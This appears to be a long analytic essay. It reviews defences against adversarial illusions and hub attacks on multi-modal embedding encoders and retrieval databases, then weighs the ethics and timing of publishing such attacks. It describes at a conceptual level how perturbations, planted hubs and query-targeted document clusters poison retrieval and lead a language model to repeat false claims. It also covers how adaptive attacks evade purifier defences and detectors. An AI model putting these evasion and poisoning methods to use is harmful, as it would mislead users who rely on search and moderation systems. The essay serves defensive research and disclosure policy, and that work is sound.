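### Retraining for robustness

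*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, May 2025) proposed leaving the encoder unchanged and adding a small network, called a head, that corrects its vectors. The method first trains the head to reproduce the encoder's vectors for ordinary inputs, then trains it on perturbed inputs so that it maps their vectors back to where they should be. For most modalities, training took under three hours on a single graphics card.

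They built heads for UniBind, a model similar to ImageBind, and compared several training objectives. For photographs, the gains were small. Unprotected UniBind classified 82.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly without an attack and 4.0% when an attacker could change each pixel by two steps. The most successful head raised accuracy under this attack to 14.5% and barely changed accuracy without one. When the attacker could change each pixel by eight steps, that head classified 5.3% correctly. Another objective did worse on photographs under attack and also lowered accuracy on unaltered ones to 63.8%, the kind of loss Zhang, Jha and colleagues had predicted.

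The higher accuracies reported for other modalities can't be valid measurements of robustness. With one of the heads, accuracy on thermal images was 74.5% without an attack, 93.0% with a two-step attack and 98.6% with an eight-step attack. Accuracy on three-dimensional point clouds rose similarly, from 31.0% to 61.5%. An attacker who can change a pixel by up to eight steps can also leave it unchanged, so a properly conducted attack never raises accuracy. Most likely, Liao and colleagues computed the perturbations against the original model and then passed the same inputs through the new heads. The heads may have learned to recognise those perturbations, which would be easier when the perturbations are larger.

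A head also gets very little information about an illusion. It receives only the vector, which the attack has moved close to the target's. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues generated pictures from the vectors of illusions, the original label was not the top label for any of the pictures. If so little of the original picture remains in the vector, no head can recover it, although one might still learn to reject such vectors.

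Lu (2025), in *RLBind*, took the more expensive route in September 2025 and retrained the encoders themselves. The starting point was LanguageBind, which ties every modality to text where ImageBind ties them to images. RLBind's first stage uses a method called FARE, which comes from an earlier project on CLIP. For each picture x, FARE searches for the perturbed version z whose vector has moved furthest, and trains the new encoder φ′ to bring that vector back to the one that the original encoder φ gave to x. The reason this helps is an inequality that holds for any text t with vector ψ(t):

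|cos(φ′(z), ψ(t)) − cos(φ(x), ψ(t))| ≤ 2 ‖φ′(z) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

The left side is the change in the picture's similarity to the text. If the perturbed picture's vector stays near the original, its similarity to every possible text, including any sentence an attacker has chosen, stays nearly the same. Illusions are dangerous because they work without knowledge of the task, and FARE addresses this. But it offers no guarantee, because training reduces the distance on the right only for the perturbations it finds.

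In the second stage, Lu adds class labels and trains the encoder so that a picture and its perturbed version get similar scores for every class. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet pictures for the encoder trained with four-step perturbations.

| Model | No attack | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | 74.1% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| After the first stage | 76.0% | 38.1% | 21.1% |
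| RLBind | 77.4% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| RLBind, all weights retrained | 83.2% | 69.1% | 57.5% |

The first row is the original LanguageBind. For the second and third rows, Lu trained only a small set of added weights. Retraining all the weights worked much better.

These are the best image results of any of the defences. The encoder still gets 69.1% of pictures right under a two-step attack, so the attacker gets the wanted label at most 30.9% of the time, and about half of those errors occur without any attack. On an unprotected ImageBind, illusions limited to a single step got the wanted label 93% of the time. But Lu tested attacks of at most four steps, and the standard illusion uses 16. All the attacks Lu tested also used the same gradient-based method that produced the training examples.

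The rise in accuracy without an attack also calls for some caution, because Lu trained and tested on the same datasets, and a second stage that used only unaltered pictures with their labels reached 80.2%. The labels can therefore explain the improvement, and it is unclear whether RLBind remains as good as LanguageBind at tasks outside its training data. In the first stage, which uses no labels, accuracy on thermal images fell from 81.7% to between 62.5% and 68.6%, depending on the version, and accuracy on sounds also fell.

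RLBind's thermal results after the second stage are striking but come from very few images. One version scored exactly 90% without an attack and under attacks of two and four steps. Lu drew ten examples per class for these tests, and the thermal dataset has two classes, so 90% presumably means 18 out of 20 images. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 68% to 99%.

### Purifying the input

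A defender can also clean the model's inputs instead of changing the model. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, November 2025) describes a defence that passes each picture through a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a short description and then redraws it from that description. Since the network has learned from ordinary pictures, it tends to redraw the content and lose the perturbation. Redrawing is partly random, so the defence redraws each picture ten times, runs the rest of the system on all ten versions, and takes a majority vote.

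Of the four projects, only this one used the illusions paper's files. Akbarian and colleagues took the perturbed images that Zhang, Jha and colleagues had released, passed them through ImageBind and generated new pictures from the resulting vectors. Without a defence, 62% of the generated pictures got the attacker's label, close to the original paper's 64%. The VAE and the vote reduced the share to 0%.

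The fall from 62% to 0% sounds decisive until one looks at the alternatives in the same paper:

| Treatment before encoding | Generated pictures with the attacker's label | Generated pictures with the original label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% |
| Mirror image | 0% | 17% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 25% |
| Random shift or distortion | 0% | 32% |
| VAE, one version | 0% | 22% |
| VAE, vote over ten versions | 0% | 43% |

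Flipping the picture left to right stops the released illusions just as completely. Those images are fragile because their makers did not design them to survive any treatment, so testing on them can't distinguish a strong defence from a weak one. The supplement to *Breaking the Illusion* also suggests this. It reports a similarity of 0.15 between an illusion's vectors before and after treatment, whether the treatment was JPEG or the VAE.

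The VAE defence is better at restoring the original meaning. Its 43% matches the 42% for generated pictures when there is no attack. Most of this advantage comes from the vote, since a single VAE version recovers the original label less often than JPEG. The other treatments apparently got only one try each. A vote over ten random distortions might have done nearly as well without an extra model. But the VAE damages ordinary pictures less. Their vectors kept a similarity of 0.93 to the originals, compared with 0.85 for JPEG in the supplement (the main paper gives 0.91). By the team's measurements, the VAE also adds under 2% to the running time of the whole system.

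Akbarian and colleagues did try an adaptive attack, in which the attacker had the VAE and optimised through it for up to 3,000 steps. Every attempt failed, and most ended with a similarity to the target below 0.19. Without the VAE, the attack usually passed a similarity of 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps.

This is better than no adaptive test, but a failed attack can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was poor. Gradient-based attacks often fail because the attack was poor. If a defence makes the gradients useless, for example through randomness, the attacker's optimisation fails even though successful perturbations exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that better adaptive attacks could break even defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks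 themselves. *Keep It Real* (2025) concludes from this history that defences without strong, tailored tests often look more robust than they are.

Several details suggest that the VAE test may have this weakness. Akbarian and colleagues attribute the attack's failure partly to the VAE, which "disrupts the gradient flow", the classic symptom. An attacker facing a defence with randomness would normally average the gradient over many random versions, but the paper describes no such averaging. The attack also used 3,000 steps, fewer than the 7,500 that Zhang, Jha and colleagues used against an undefended encoder. The paper reports no attack without gradients, such as the query-only one in the illusions paper. Elsewhere, Akbarian and colleagues say that the attacker in their evaluation cannot optimise through the purifier.

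Research on purifying images for ordinary classifiers gives further reason for doubt. Much of it uses diffusion models, which add noise to a picture and then remove it. *FlowPure* (2025) states that researchers have frequently overestimated the robustness of these purifiers, and that a newer adaptive attack, DiffHammer, does better against them than earlier tests did. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) raises the same concern about randomness hiding weakness from gradient-based attacks.

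The choice of attack matters a great deal. A common shortcut is to compute gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works well against blurring and JPEG, which alter a picture slightly, and poorly against diffusion models, which alter it more. The VAE seems to change ordinary pictures about as little as JPEG does, judging by their vectors, so the shortcut is an obvious attack to try on it.

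*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how large the difference can be in a test of AI agents on 60 web-shop pages with perturbed images. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With a defence that adds random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%, even though the attack averaged over only two random draws per step. These results don't prove that the VAE defence would fail, but its adaptive test is too limited to show that it would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

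### Finding hubs in a database

Defending against hubs is different because the defender can look for items that turn up too often. Retrieval researchers already had methods for suppressing natural hubs, mostly by lowering the scores of items that are close to everything. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested such methods in December 2024 and found the methods do not work against hubs aimed at a particular topic.

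*Adversarial Hubness Detector*, published in February 2026 by a mostly Cisco-based team, presents a scanner that runs up to 10,000 sample queries against a database and counts how often each item appears among the 20 nearest results. It compares each count with the median rather than the average, which a few extreme hubs could distort. It also groups the queries by meaning and measures how evenly each item's appearances are spread across the groups. A soup recipe should appear mainly for queries about soup, while a general-purpose hub appears across all the groups. The scanner combines these and other signals into one score, and a person inspects the highest-scoring items.

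In galleries of about 5,000 food photographs or everyday scenes, each with ten planted hubs, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and the top twenty included all ten. The first result is the paper's headline figure of 90% recall at a 0.2% "alert budget", the share of items that someone has to inspect. With only ten hubs per gallery, finding nine is compatible with a true recall from about 56% to nearly 100%.

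The planted hubs were probably easier to find than real ones, because the team followed the published method but optimised the vectors directly, without requiring that a slightly altered picture could produce them. Such a vector can sit exactly at the centre of the queries. The hub experiments on ImageBind showed that an altered picture gets close to the centre but doesn't reach it, so it should stand out somewhat less.

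Topic-specific hubs were harder to find. When the team added 15 harmless items that naturally appeared for many queries, those items filled the top of the list, and the scanner found none of the ten hubs within its budget. It found all ten when it used only queries about the right topic. An operator who does not know which topic is under attack would have to scan each topic separately and inspect a new list of items each time.

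The paper also reports a "production validation" on a million passages of web text from a public dataset, not in a live service. Every passage the scanner singled out for inspection scored below 10, while hubs in the small galleries had scored between 13 and 17. This is encouraging about false alarms, but the team did not plant any hubs among the million passages.

The team states that it tested the scanner only against simulated attackers who knew nothing about the detection method. It leaves attackers who adapt to the method for future work.

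Other researchers have begun to fill this gap for text. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, reran Cisco's scanner in June 2026 on 100,000 documents and found that it caught every planted hub. They proposed running a similar check before a document enters the database. Their gate counts how many of a fixed set of test queries would return the new document in their top ten results, and holds the document back if the count is too high. It caught all the effective hubs at its main setting and wrongly held back about 1% of ordinary documents. But it also held back 86% of natural hubs, because counting appearances doesn't distinguish these harmless documents from an attack.

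Two months later, the same two researchers defeated their own gate in *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026). The attacker adds ten documents that all lie close to a single query. None appears for enough test queries to look suspicious, but together they take all ten places in the results for that query. In a complete system, the language model repeated the attacker's false claim for 88% of targets. The best trained detector that used only the documents and the test queries caught 4.2% of these attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, while one that also used users' actual queries caught all of them.

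This attack targets one query and does not create a hub, so it does not show that hub detection fails to find hubs. But Cisco's scanner also relies on sample queries, and would probably miss such a group of documents unless the samples came from real users. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against a related attack in which the attacker inserts vectors near the centres of clusters. Detection stopped some versions but not others, and the methods for suppressing natural hubs either reduced search accuracy considerably or gave little protection.

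### From citation to adoption

The table sets the four defences against the four conditions.

| Defence | Cites the attack | Uses its artefacts | Withstands an adaptive attack | Adopted in a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Yes, with wrong details | No | Not shown; the tests seem to have bypassed the heads | None reported |
| Lu | No | No | Partly, for images and up to four steps | None reported |
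| Akbarian and colleagues | Yes | Yes, the perturbed images | One limited test | None reported |
| *Adversarial Hubness Detector* | Yes, the hub paper | Rebuilt the method from its description | Not tested | Free software; no use in a product reported |

Citations are weak evidence of influence. Liao and colleagues mention the illusions paper as earlier work on ImageBind's weakness, but their reference list gives it the wrong title and the repository number of a different paper. Their experiments use a standard set of attacks on classifiers, which try to cause any error, rather than attacks that aim for a chosen target. Lu does not cite the illusions paper and knows of LanguageBind's weakness from Liao and colleagues. The link from the attack to RLBind is therefore indirect and weak.

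In one case, the released images let Akbarian and colleagues compare their results directly with the original ones, but also made a weak test easy to run. Testing the VAE on the JPEG-resistant illusions instead would have been more informative, because simple compression does not stop those. Whether to release such files is a separate decision, which depends on what attackers could do with them.

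The link between published attacks and stronger embeddings is weakest at adoption. None of the four papers names a commercial embedding that uses its defence. Cisco's scanner comes closest, since a large company helped to build it and it connects to widely used vector databases, including Pinecone's. Customers can use those connections to scan a database, but they do not show that the database companies run the scanner themselves. One of Akbarian's co-authors works at Google DeepMind and had an advisory role, which suggests only some interest. Zhang, Jha and colleagues wrote that no existing multi-modal embedding appeared to use certified robustness.

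Vendors may have defences that they do not describe, since a public description would help attackers adapt. They may also be protected by accident, because many websites compress uploaded pictures to save space. Compression would spoil an ordinary illusion before it reached the encoder, but not one designed to survive JPEG. To find out how well a commercial embedding resists illusions, an outsider would have to attack it, as Zhang, Jha and colleagues did with Titan.

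### How long it took, and what would have happened anyway

Zhang, Jha and colleagues posted the first version of the illusions paper in August 2023. The defence by Liao and colleagues came after 21 months, RLBind after 25 and the VAE defence after 27. The hub paper appeared as a preprint in December 2024, and Cisco's scanner followed 14 months later. By the time the VAE defence appeared, Amazon had released Titan's successor, Nova.

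These delays measure how long defenders took, not the benefit of publication. That benefit is how much sooner a working defence arrives than it would have if the attack had not been published. If the defence would have arrived in the same month anyway, the attack paper contributed nothing to it, however short the delay.

Much of the work on retraining would probably have happened anyway. Lu recounts that a method called TeCoA trained CLIP on perturbed images in 2022, before the illusions paper existed. Robust CLIP, which introduced FARE, followed in 2024. Researchers had known for years that small perturbations fool image classifiers, and CLIP's popularity was reason enough to try the standard remedy on it. The illusions paper cites work from 2020 and 2022 on adversarial training for contrastive models. RLBind takes its first stage directly from Robust CLIP, and two of the three objectives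 that Liao and colleagues tested come from the same line of research. Neither project would probably have been much delayed without the illusions paper.

The case for the VAE defence is more mixed. Purifying images with autoencoders is an old idea, and Akbarian and colleagues cite a version from 2017 that adaptive attacks later broke. But they set out to stop illusions in particular, used the released images and compared their defence with the countermeasures in the original paper. Their defence would hardly exist in its present form without that publication. It has added little to security so far, because flipping the images stops the same attack and the adaptive test does not settle the main question.

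Publication made the clearest difference with hubs. The older methods dealt with natural hubs and failed against topic-specific ones, so researchers had little reason to look for deliberate hubs until somebody demonstrated them. Cisco's team built its scanner around the published attack. Within six months of the scanner's release, Pathak and Sharma reproduced its results, proposed an earlier check and broke that check themselves. Somebody else might have discovered adversarial hubs a year or two later, so even here the gain is in how soon the defences arrived. The later steps also concern text, and nobody in this line of work has yet tested a hub detector against an image perturbed by someone who knew about the detector.

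## Weighing the harm of publishing against the benefit

An author with a new attack has to weigh how much publishing it would help attackers against how much it would help defenders, without knowing either in advance. People who argue about "publishing an attack" often mean different things, so it helps to separate three decisions: whether to study the attack at all, whether to tell the public that it exists, and whether to explain how it works.

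Studying an attack usually harms nobody as long as the researchers work on their own copies of the system. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) describes a fictional exception, in which a team's scan of the internet crashes insulin pumps in hospitals. The equivalent here would be to upload a hub to a real online shop and wait to see which customers are shown it, which neither the illusions team nor the hub team did.

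Announcing that an attack exists lets customers rely less on the embedding, but attackers also learn that trying to develop one will succeed. Explaining the method lets other researchers reproduce the attack and test defences against it, but it also lets attackers copy it.

Announcing that illusions are possible reveals almost as much as explaining how to make them. A specialist who hears that someone can move a picture's vector onto that of any sentence will soon guess the method, because the attack applies a well-known procedure to an obvious objective. Announcing hubs reveals a little less, because the idea of aiming at the average of many queries is less obvious.

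The ethics section of the illusions paper is a single sentence, in which Zhang, Jha and colleagues say the "only purpose" of analysing the weakness is stronger embeddings and defences. Read literally, that is a reason for studying the attack. They say elsewhere that they released their code and models to help research on embedding security. The ethics section does not weigh the study or the release against possible misuse.

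### Good intentions and foreseeable harm

The *doctrine of double effect* is one traditional answer to the question of when an act is permissible if it does good but also foreseeably does harm. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the doctrine back at least to Thomas Aquinas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, later versions all distinguish between causing grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end and causing it as a means to that end. The standard examples involve killing, which is far more serious than rigging a product search, but the doctrine's conditions still show which questions a statement of purpose leaves unanswered.

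There are four conditions: the act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must not want the harm, the good must not come about through the harm, and the good must be large enough to justify the harm. Publishing true findings easily meets the first condition. The "only purpose" sentence addresses the second, and there is no reason to doubt it.

The condition about wanting also requires an agent who could attain the good effect without the bad one to do so, according to First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*. An author therefore has to ask whether publishing less would do the same good. The one later defence that reused files from an attack paper needed only the perturbed pictures, not the attack code. This suggests that some of the risk was avoidable, although nobody could have known in 2023 which files defenders would want.

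The condition about means is a problem for one common argument for publishing. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes a tradition of "full disclosure", in which researchers publish flaws openly to force defenders to act. If a vendor acts only once criminals have started attacking its customers, the harm causes the improvement, and the doctrine forbids aiming at that harm. If the vendor acts because customers ask awkward questions, the improvement does not depend on the harm. The purpose that Zhang, Jha and colleagues give meets the condition, since other researchers can build defences without anybody being attacked.

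A researcher's intentions have no bearing on whether the harm of publishing is proportionate to the benefit. Someone with excellent motives can publish something that does more harm than good, and the only way to tell is to estimate both.

### What people are owed

Weighing harms against benefits is only one way to decide whether to publish. Kohno and colleagues compare judging an act by its outcomes (*consequentialist* ethics) with judging it by duties and rights (*deontological* ethics). They built scenarios in which the two lead to different conclusions. In one, researchers find a flaw that nobody can patch in an implant whose maker has gone bankrupt. About 85,000 people in the United States have the implant, which extends patients' lives by ten years on average. Kohno and colleagues stipulate that no attacker will ever use the flaw.

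The consequentialist does not tell patients, because they may be frightened into having the implant removed and die sooner. Patients have a right to make informed decisions about their own bodies, so the deontologist tells them, even if most would have preferred not to know.

The operator of a website that screens uploads with a commercial embedding resembles the patient in some ways, relying on something with a weakness and unable to judge the risk until somebody describes it. The operator is owed the knowledge that the attack exists and roughly how often it works, but it is hard to see a right to the method, let alone to working code. So the argument from duty supports announcing an attack much more strongly than explaining it. Kohno and colleagues also point out a limit to this argument in the implant case. If disclosure led attackers to compromise more devices, the rights of those victims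 would count too.

Security researchers have their own principles, which draw on both kinds of ethics. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Menlo Report* (2012) adapts the 1979 Belmont Report, a guide for medical and behavioural research, to research on computers and networks. It keeps Belmont's respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and adds respect for law and public interest.

Respect for persons covers people whom the research affects without their consent, which for illusions means almost everyone affected. Under beneficence, researchers should reduce harm as well as weigh it. The illusions paper does less well on justice, which concerns who carries the burdens and who gets the benefits. A small developer who downloaded ImageBind is exposed to a white-box attack that is almost certain to succeed and has no vendor to send a fix, while a large company with a closed model has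 its own engineers and faces a weaker attack. Under the last principle, researchers should obey the law and be open about what they did, which favours publishing at least something.

When principles conflict, somebody has to decide which comes first. Kohno and colleagues warn against choosing the outcome and then looking for a framework that justifies it. Academics face this temptation because their careers depend on publications. Kohno and colleagues remove this pressure from the basic version of their disclosure scenario by making all the researchers tenured professors who do not need another paper.

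### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the most useful account of the consequences of publishing. It was written after OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. Critics of that decision borrowed their arguments from software security, where publishing flaws is normal. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments hold outside that field. They proposed checking what attackers and defenders would each have known without publication, and what each could do with the new knowledge.

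The table compares their account of an ordinary software flaw with what the evidence suggests about illusions.

| What matters | Ordinary software flaw | Adversarial illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Often, since new flaws turn up constantly | Specialists could; most others probably not |
| Does a fix remove the weakness? | Usually | No known fix does |
| How long does a fix take? | Often weeks | Years so far |
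| How does a fix spread? | Automatic updates, or a change to the website | The vendor can replace a hosted model, but old copies of open models stay in use |

Most of these differences count against publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. Their conclusion only partly applies here, because their main examples are uses of AI against people, such as cloning a chief executive's voice for a phone call. That attack exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which engineers cannot patch. An illusion exploits a computer system, which its owner can change, so embeddings fall somewhere between software and the uses of AI against people.

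Secrecy can be useful even if it doesn't stop the most capable attackers. Those who favour publishing usually point out, correctly, that no vendor can hide the fact that related pictures and texts lie far apart in the embedding space, because anyone can download an open encoder and experiment with it in private. But Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should consider everyone who might misuse the work. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use an attack but could not have discovered it. Publishing the idea helps strong teams that had nearly found it, whereas publishing code mainly helps weaker ones.

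A related argument for publishing is that another research group will soon publish the attack anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group can use the next one as an excuse. An author who follows that advice has to apply it to the benefits as well. A field that held back all such attacks would also take longer to build defences, so the author should compare publishing with what would happen in that slower field, not in one where another group publishes next year.

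Publishing an attack also gives defenders something to test against. Without the hub paper, the older methods against natural hubs might still look adequate. Authors could share such attacks privately with known defenders, and for a single commercial product that may be enough. Private sharing works less well for research, because nobody knows in advance who will have the useful idea. Pathak and Sharma, who proposed a check for hubs in text and then broke it, would probably not have been on anyone's list of trusted recipients in 2024.

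The most serious argument for restraint is that no patch exists. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and a lock in 2003. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. An embedding vendor faces a milder version of this problem. Even after it trains a better encoder, customers may have to recompute every vector in their databases, since vectors from different encoders are generally not comparable.

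Customers can reduce the risk from a weakness even when no patch exists. A shop can stop basing its recommendations on a single top result, and a moderator can add a second check after the embedding. These steps require effort, and nobody will take them without knowing about the attack. The lack of a patch is therefore a better reason to withhold details of the attack than to keep silent about it.

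Another argument for restraint is that more people can now use a published attack. Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents have sharply lowered the skill a person needs for hacking, and that the short-term effect favours attackers. If a tool lowers the barrier to misuse much more than it helps defence, they write, the ethical course would be to withhold it. But the same agents make withholding the tool less effective, because somebody who cannot program can ask an agent to rebuild the attack from the paper's description. Agents may extend the Goldilocks zone to people with little skill and also take some skilled people out of it, because they could now discover the attack themselves. It is unclear which effect is larger.

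Even papers on defence can help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a fake news generator whose makers also built a detector for its articles. When the makers used the detector to filter the articles, those that passed were harder to detect. An attacker can likewise run Cisco's free scanner on a hub before uploading it.

### An illustrative model

Kohno and colleagues put some of these arguments into numbers in one of their scenarios. A company has ten million users and needs six months to build a patch. Attackers need three months to exploit a published flaw, and would otherwise launch an attack of their own after a year. The company will ignore a private warning and sue to stop the paper. If the researchers publish without warning, users are exposed for three months before the patch arrives. If they warn the company first, it blocks the paper, the attackers strike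 after a year, and users are then exposed for six months. With 15% of users affected each month, publishing without warning leads to 4.5 million victims and warning first leads to 9 million.

The same counting works for embeddings with longer delays. Suppose that a working defence is in use T1 months after publication, and that it would have taken T0 months without publication. Attackers would have had the attack anyway for a share q of T0. If every month in which attackers have the attack and defenders have no defence does equal harm, then publishing reduces harm when

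T1 < q × T0

With invented values of T1 = 24 months and T0 = 60 months, withholding the attack leads to 30 months of exposure if q is 0.5, while publishing it leads to 24, so publishing is better. If q is 0.3, withholding leads to 18 months of exposure and is better. The two options are equal at q = 0.4.

In this example, publishing brings a defence 36 months sooner, so the condition for it to reduce harm is that attackers would have found the attack by themselves in less than 36 months. They would have needed 30 months at q = 0.5 and 42 months at q = 0.3.

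The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. One unit is the harm done in one month at the starting level.

| Assumptions | Harm if published | Harm if withheld | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 24 | 30 | Publishing |
| q = 0.3 | 24 | 18 | Withholding |
| q = 0.5, publication raises monthly harm by half | 36 | 30 | Withholding |
| q = 0.5, T0 = 36 | 24 | 18 | Withholding |
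| q = 0.3, harm grows by 1% a month | 27 | 30 | Publishing |

The weakest assumption is that monthly harm is the same whether or not the attack is published. Publication gives the attack to people who could not have found it themselves, so more attackers will probably use it in each month of exposure. At q = 0.5, withholding is better if publication raises monthly harm by just over 25%, and releasing working code might be enough to cause that increase.

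Growth in the use of embeddings, by contrast, favours publishing. Publishing exposes systems to attack in the first two years, while withholding exposes them at the end, when more search engines and moderation systems may depend on embeddings. Even 1% growth a month changes the answer at q = 0.3.

T0 matters a great deal, but nobody can observe it. T1 is somewhat easier to estimate, and 24 months was too optimistic for illusions, because 40 months after the paper first appeared, no vendor is known to have adopted a defence that withstands the attack. With q at 0.5, T0 would have to be more than 80 months for publishing to be the better choice. If no defence ever arrives, publishing can only add months of exposure, and its only benefit is that people rely less on embeddings, which the model leaves out.

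It also leaves out scientific value and the right to know, as do Shevlane and Dafoe, who confine their framework to security. These two considerations may decide the question for illusions. With no confirmed use by criminals so far, the monthly harm has been close to zero on either path. A difference of some months between the paths therefore changes the total harm very little, and is a weak reason to keep customers uninformed.

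### How AI changes the sum

AI that finds flaws would raise q if it let attackers discover an attack sooner. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents now let different people find the same software flaw independently and cheaply. They report that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release, about ten times as many as with its predecessor. Attackers with a comparable model could search in the same way. An agent told to look for weaknesses in an encoder might well try an illusion early on, although attacks on embeddings are not software bugs.

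However, AI raises q, and so strengthens the case for publishing, only if it speeds up attackers' discovery more than it speeds up defenders who are working without the publication. If AI halves all the delays in the example, so that T1 is 12 months, T0 is 30 months and attackers need half as long to find the attack, q and the answer stay the same.

Landolt and colleagues model a related decision about releasing an AI model that can find and exploit flaws. A company first chooses how many weeks to reserve the new model for defenders. Defenders and attackers then race. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a patch that the defender has shipped. A defender has to find the flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Each week's attempt at a step succeeds with probability κ, so the step takes 1/κ weeks on average.

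With their estimates for Mythos Preview, an attacker needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker who still has the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly 12. A head start for defenders therefore puts them in front, while giving both sides the new model leaves them behind.

In the full game, when the attacker and the defender both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly changed. The best policy for the Mythos release was to give defenders a 24-week head start, which brought the frequency back to 0.27. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the simulations, depending on the models compared.

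Those probabilities are less certain than they look. Landolt and colleagues got them by asking GPT-5.1 to role-play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. They attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete. But by the same calculation, a defender using GPT-4o would have shipped a patch in about 35 weeks, before an attacker using GPT-4o was ready at 39 weeks. The advantage therefore also depends on what recent models are good at.

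An attack paper gives attackers and defenders the same knowledge on the same day, and defenders usually need longer to act on it. Telling defenders early helps only if they can use the extra time. Twenty-four weeks is plenty for many software patches, but the first of the later defences against attacks like illusions took 21 months to appear.

Landolt and colleagues also cite a 2019 model by Canann, in which disclosure helps only if attackers could easily find the flaws anyway and enough users install the fixes. In the terms used above, q has to be high and T1 short. AI may be making flaws easier to find, but embeddings still have no fix for users to install.

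### When the perturbation protects someone

Artists use the same kind of perturbation to defend themselves. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, slightly alters a picture so that an image generator's encoder places it near a different style. A generator trained on the altered pictures to imitate the artist should then produce the wrong style. Nightshade, from the same group, tries to spoil the training itself, for instance by making a generator learn that pictures of dogs show cats. In these cases, the attacker is the person who gets round the perturbation.

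In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested popular tools against style imitation, which have been downloaded millions of times. Simple methods, including ordinary software for enlarging images, were enough to defeat the tools. A user study confirmed that people could easily bypass all the existing protections. The researchers concluded that the tools give artists a false sense of security and urged others to develop alternatives. Their result concerns style imitation, so it applies more directly to Glaze than to Nightshade.

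Publishing this exposes people who have done nothing wrong and who are mostly less able than Amazon to respond. The makers of such tools can also reasonably defend imperfect protection. A year earlier, *My Art My Choice* (2023) had presented a similar tool as an interim measure, because regulation was not yet mature enough to protect creative rights. Its makers point out that companies train on artists' work without permission or payment. On this view, an imperfect tool is still useful if it makes copying harder until the law catches up, and publishing a bypass shortens the time it can do so.

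The amount of trouble the tools cause is therefore crucial, and Hönig and colleagues found that they cause very little. A company can enlarge millions of pictures automatically, and an imitator may enlarge them by accident while preparing them. In the model's terms, q is close to 1. The people most likely to learn from the paper are casual imitators who would otherwise have given up at the first bad result, so some artists probably lost protection because of it.

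However, an artist can't recall a picture that others have already copied, whereas a vendor of commercial embeddings can replace its encoder. Someone who saved the picture can wait for a better way to remove the perturbation Glaze added, and an improved version of Glaze protects only what the artist posts afterwards. Artists who trust the tool may also publish work they would otherwise have kept offline, and every month of misplaced trust adds pictures that nobody can protect later. The case for telling artists promptly about an attack is therefore much stronger than the case for telling a vendor's customers.

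Hönig and colleagues could hardly have given the warning without revealing the method. Enlarging an image is such an ordinary step that naming it explains the attack. If they had announced only that the tools fail, artists would have had to decide which research team to believe.

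## Deciding whom to tell before publication, and when

An author who has decided to publish an attack can still tell some people before the rest. Security researchers usually do this through *coordinated disclosure*. They describe the flaw privately to the company that can fix it, agree on a publication date, and keep quiet until then, a period called the *embargo*. This usually works for ordinary software because the faulty code has an owner who can repair it in weeks or months. Nobody owns the weakness behind adversarial illusions, and no vendor has announced a repair. An author who follows the usual steps unchanged may tell only one of many affected companies, or wait for a fix that never comes.

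### A compromise between researchers and vendors

Coordinated disclosure grew out of a long dispute. According to Happe and colleagues, many practitioners wanted full, open disclosure of flaws because they thought defenders had to know about them, while vendors and computer emergency response teams preferred to deal with flaws privately first. Customers cannot protect themselves from a flaw that only the vendor knows about, and the vendor has little reason to pay for a repair, but telling everybody at once lets attackers start work on the same day as the vendor's engineers. An embargo with a fixed end gives the vendor time to work on a repair before the flaw becomes public, and the deadline gives it a reason to use that time.

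Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call the older disclosure norms a hard-won compromise. Under those norms, they write, an embargo lasted a few months, and researchers could still privately warn other affected parties during that time.

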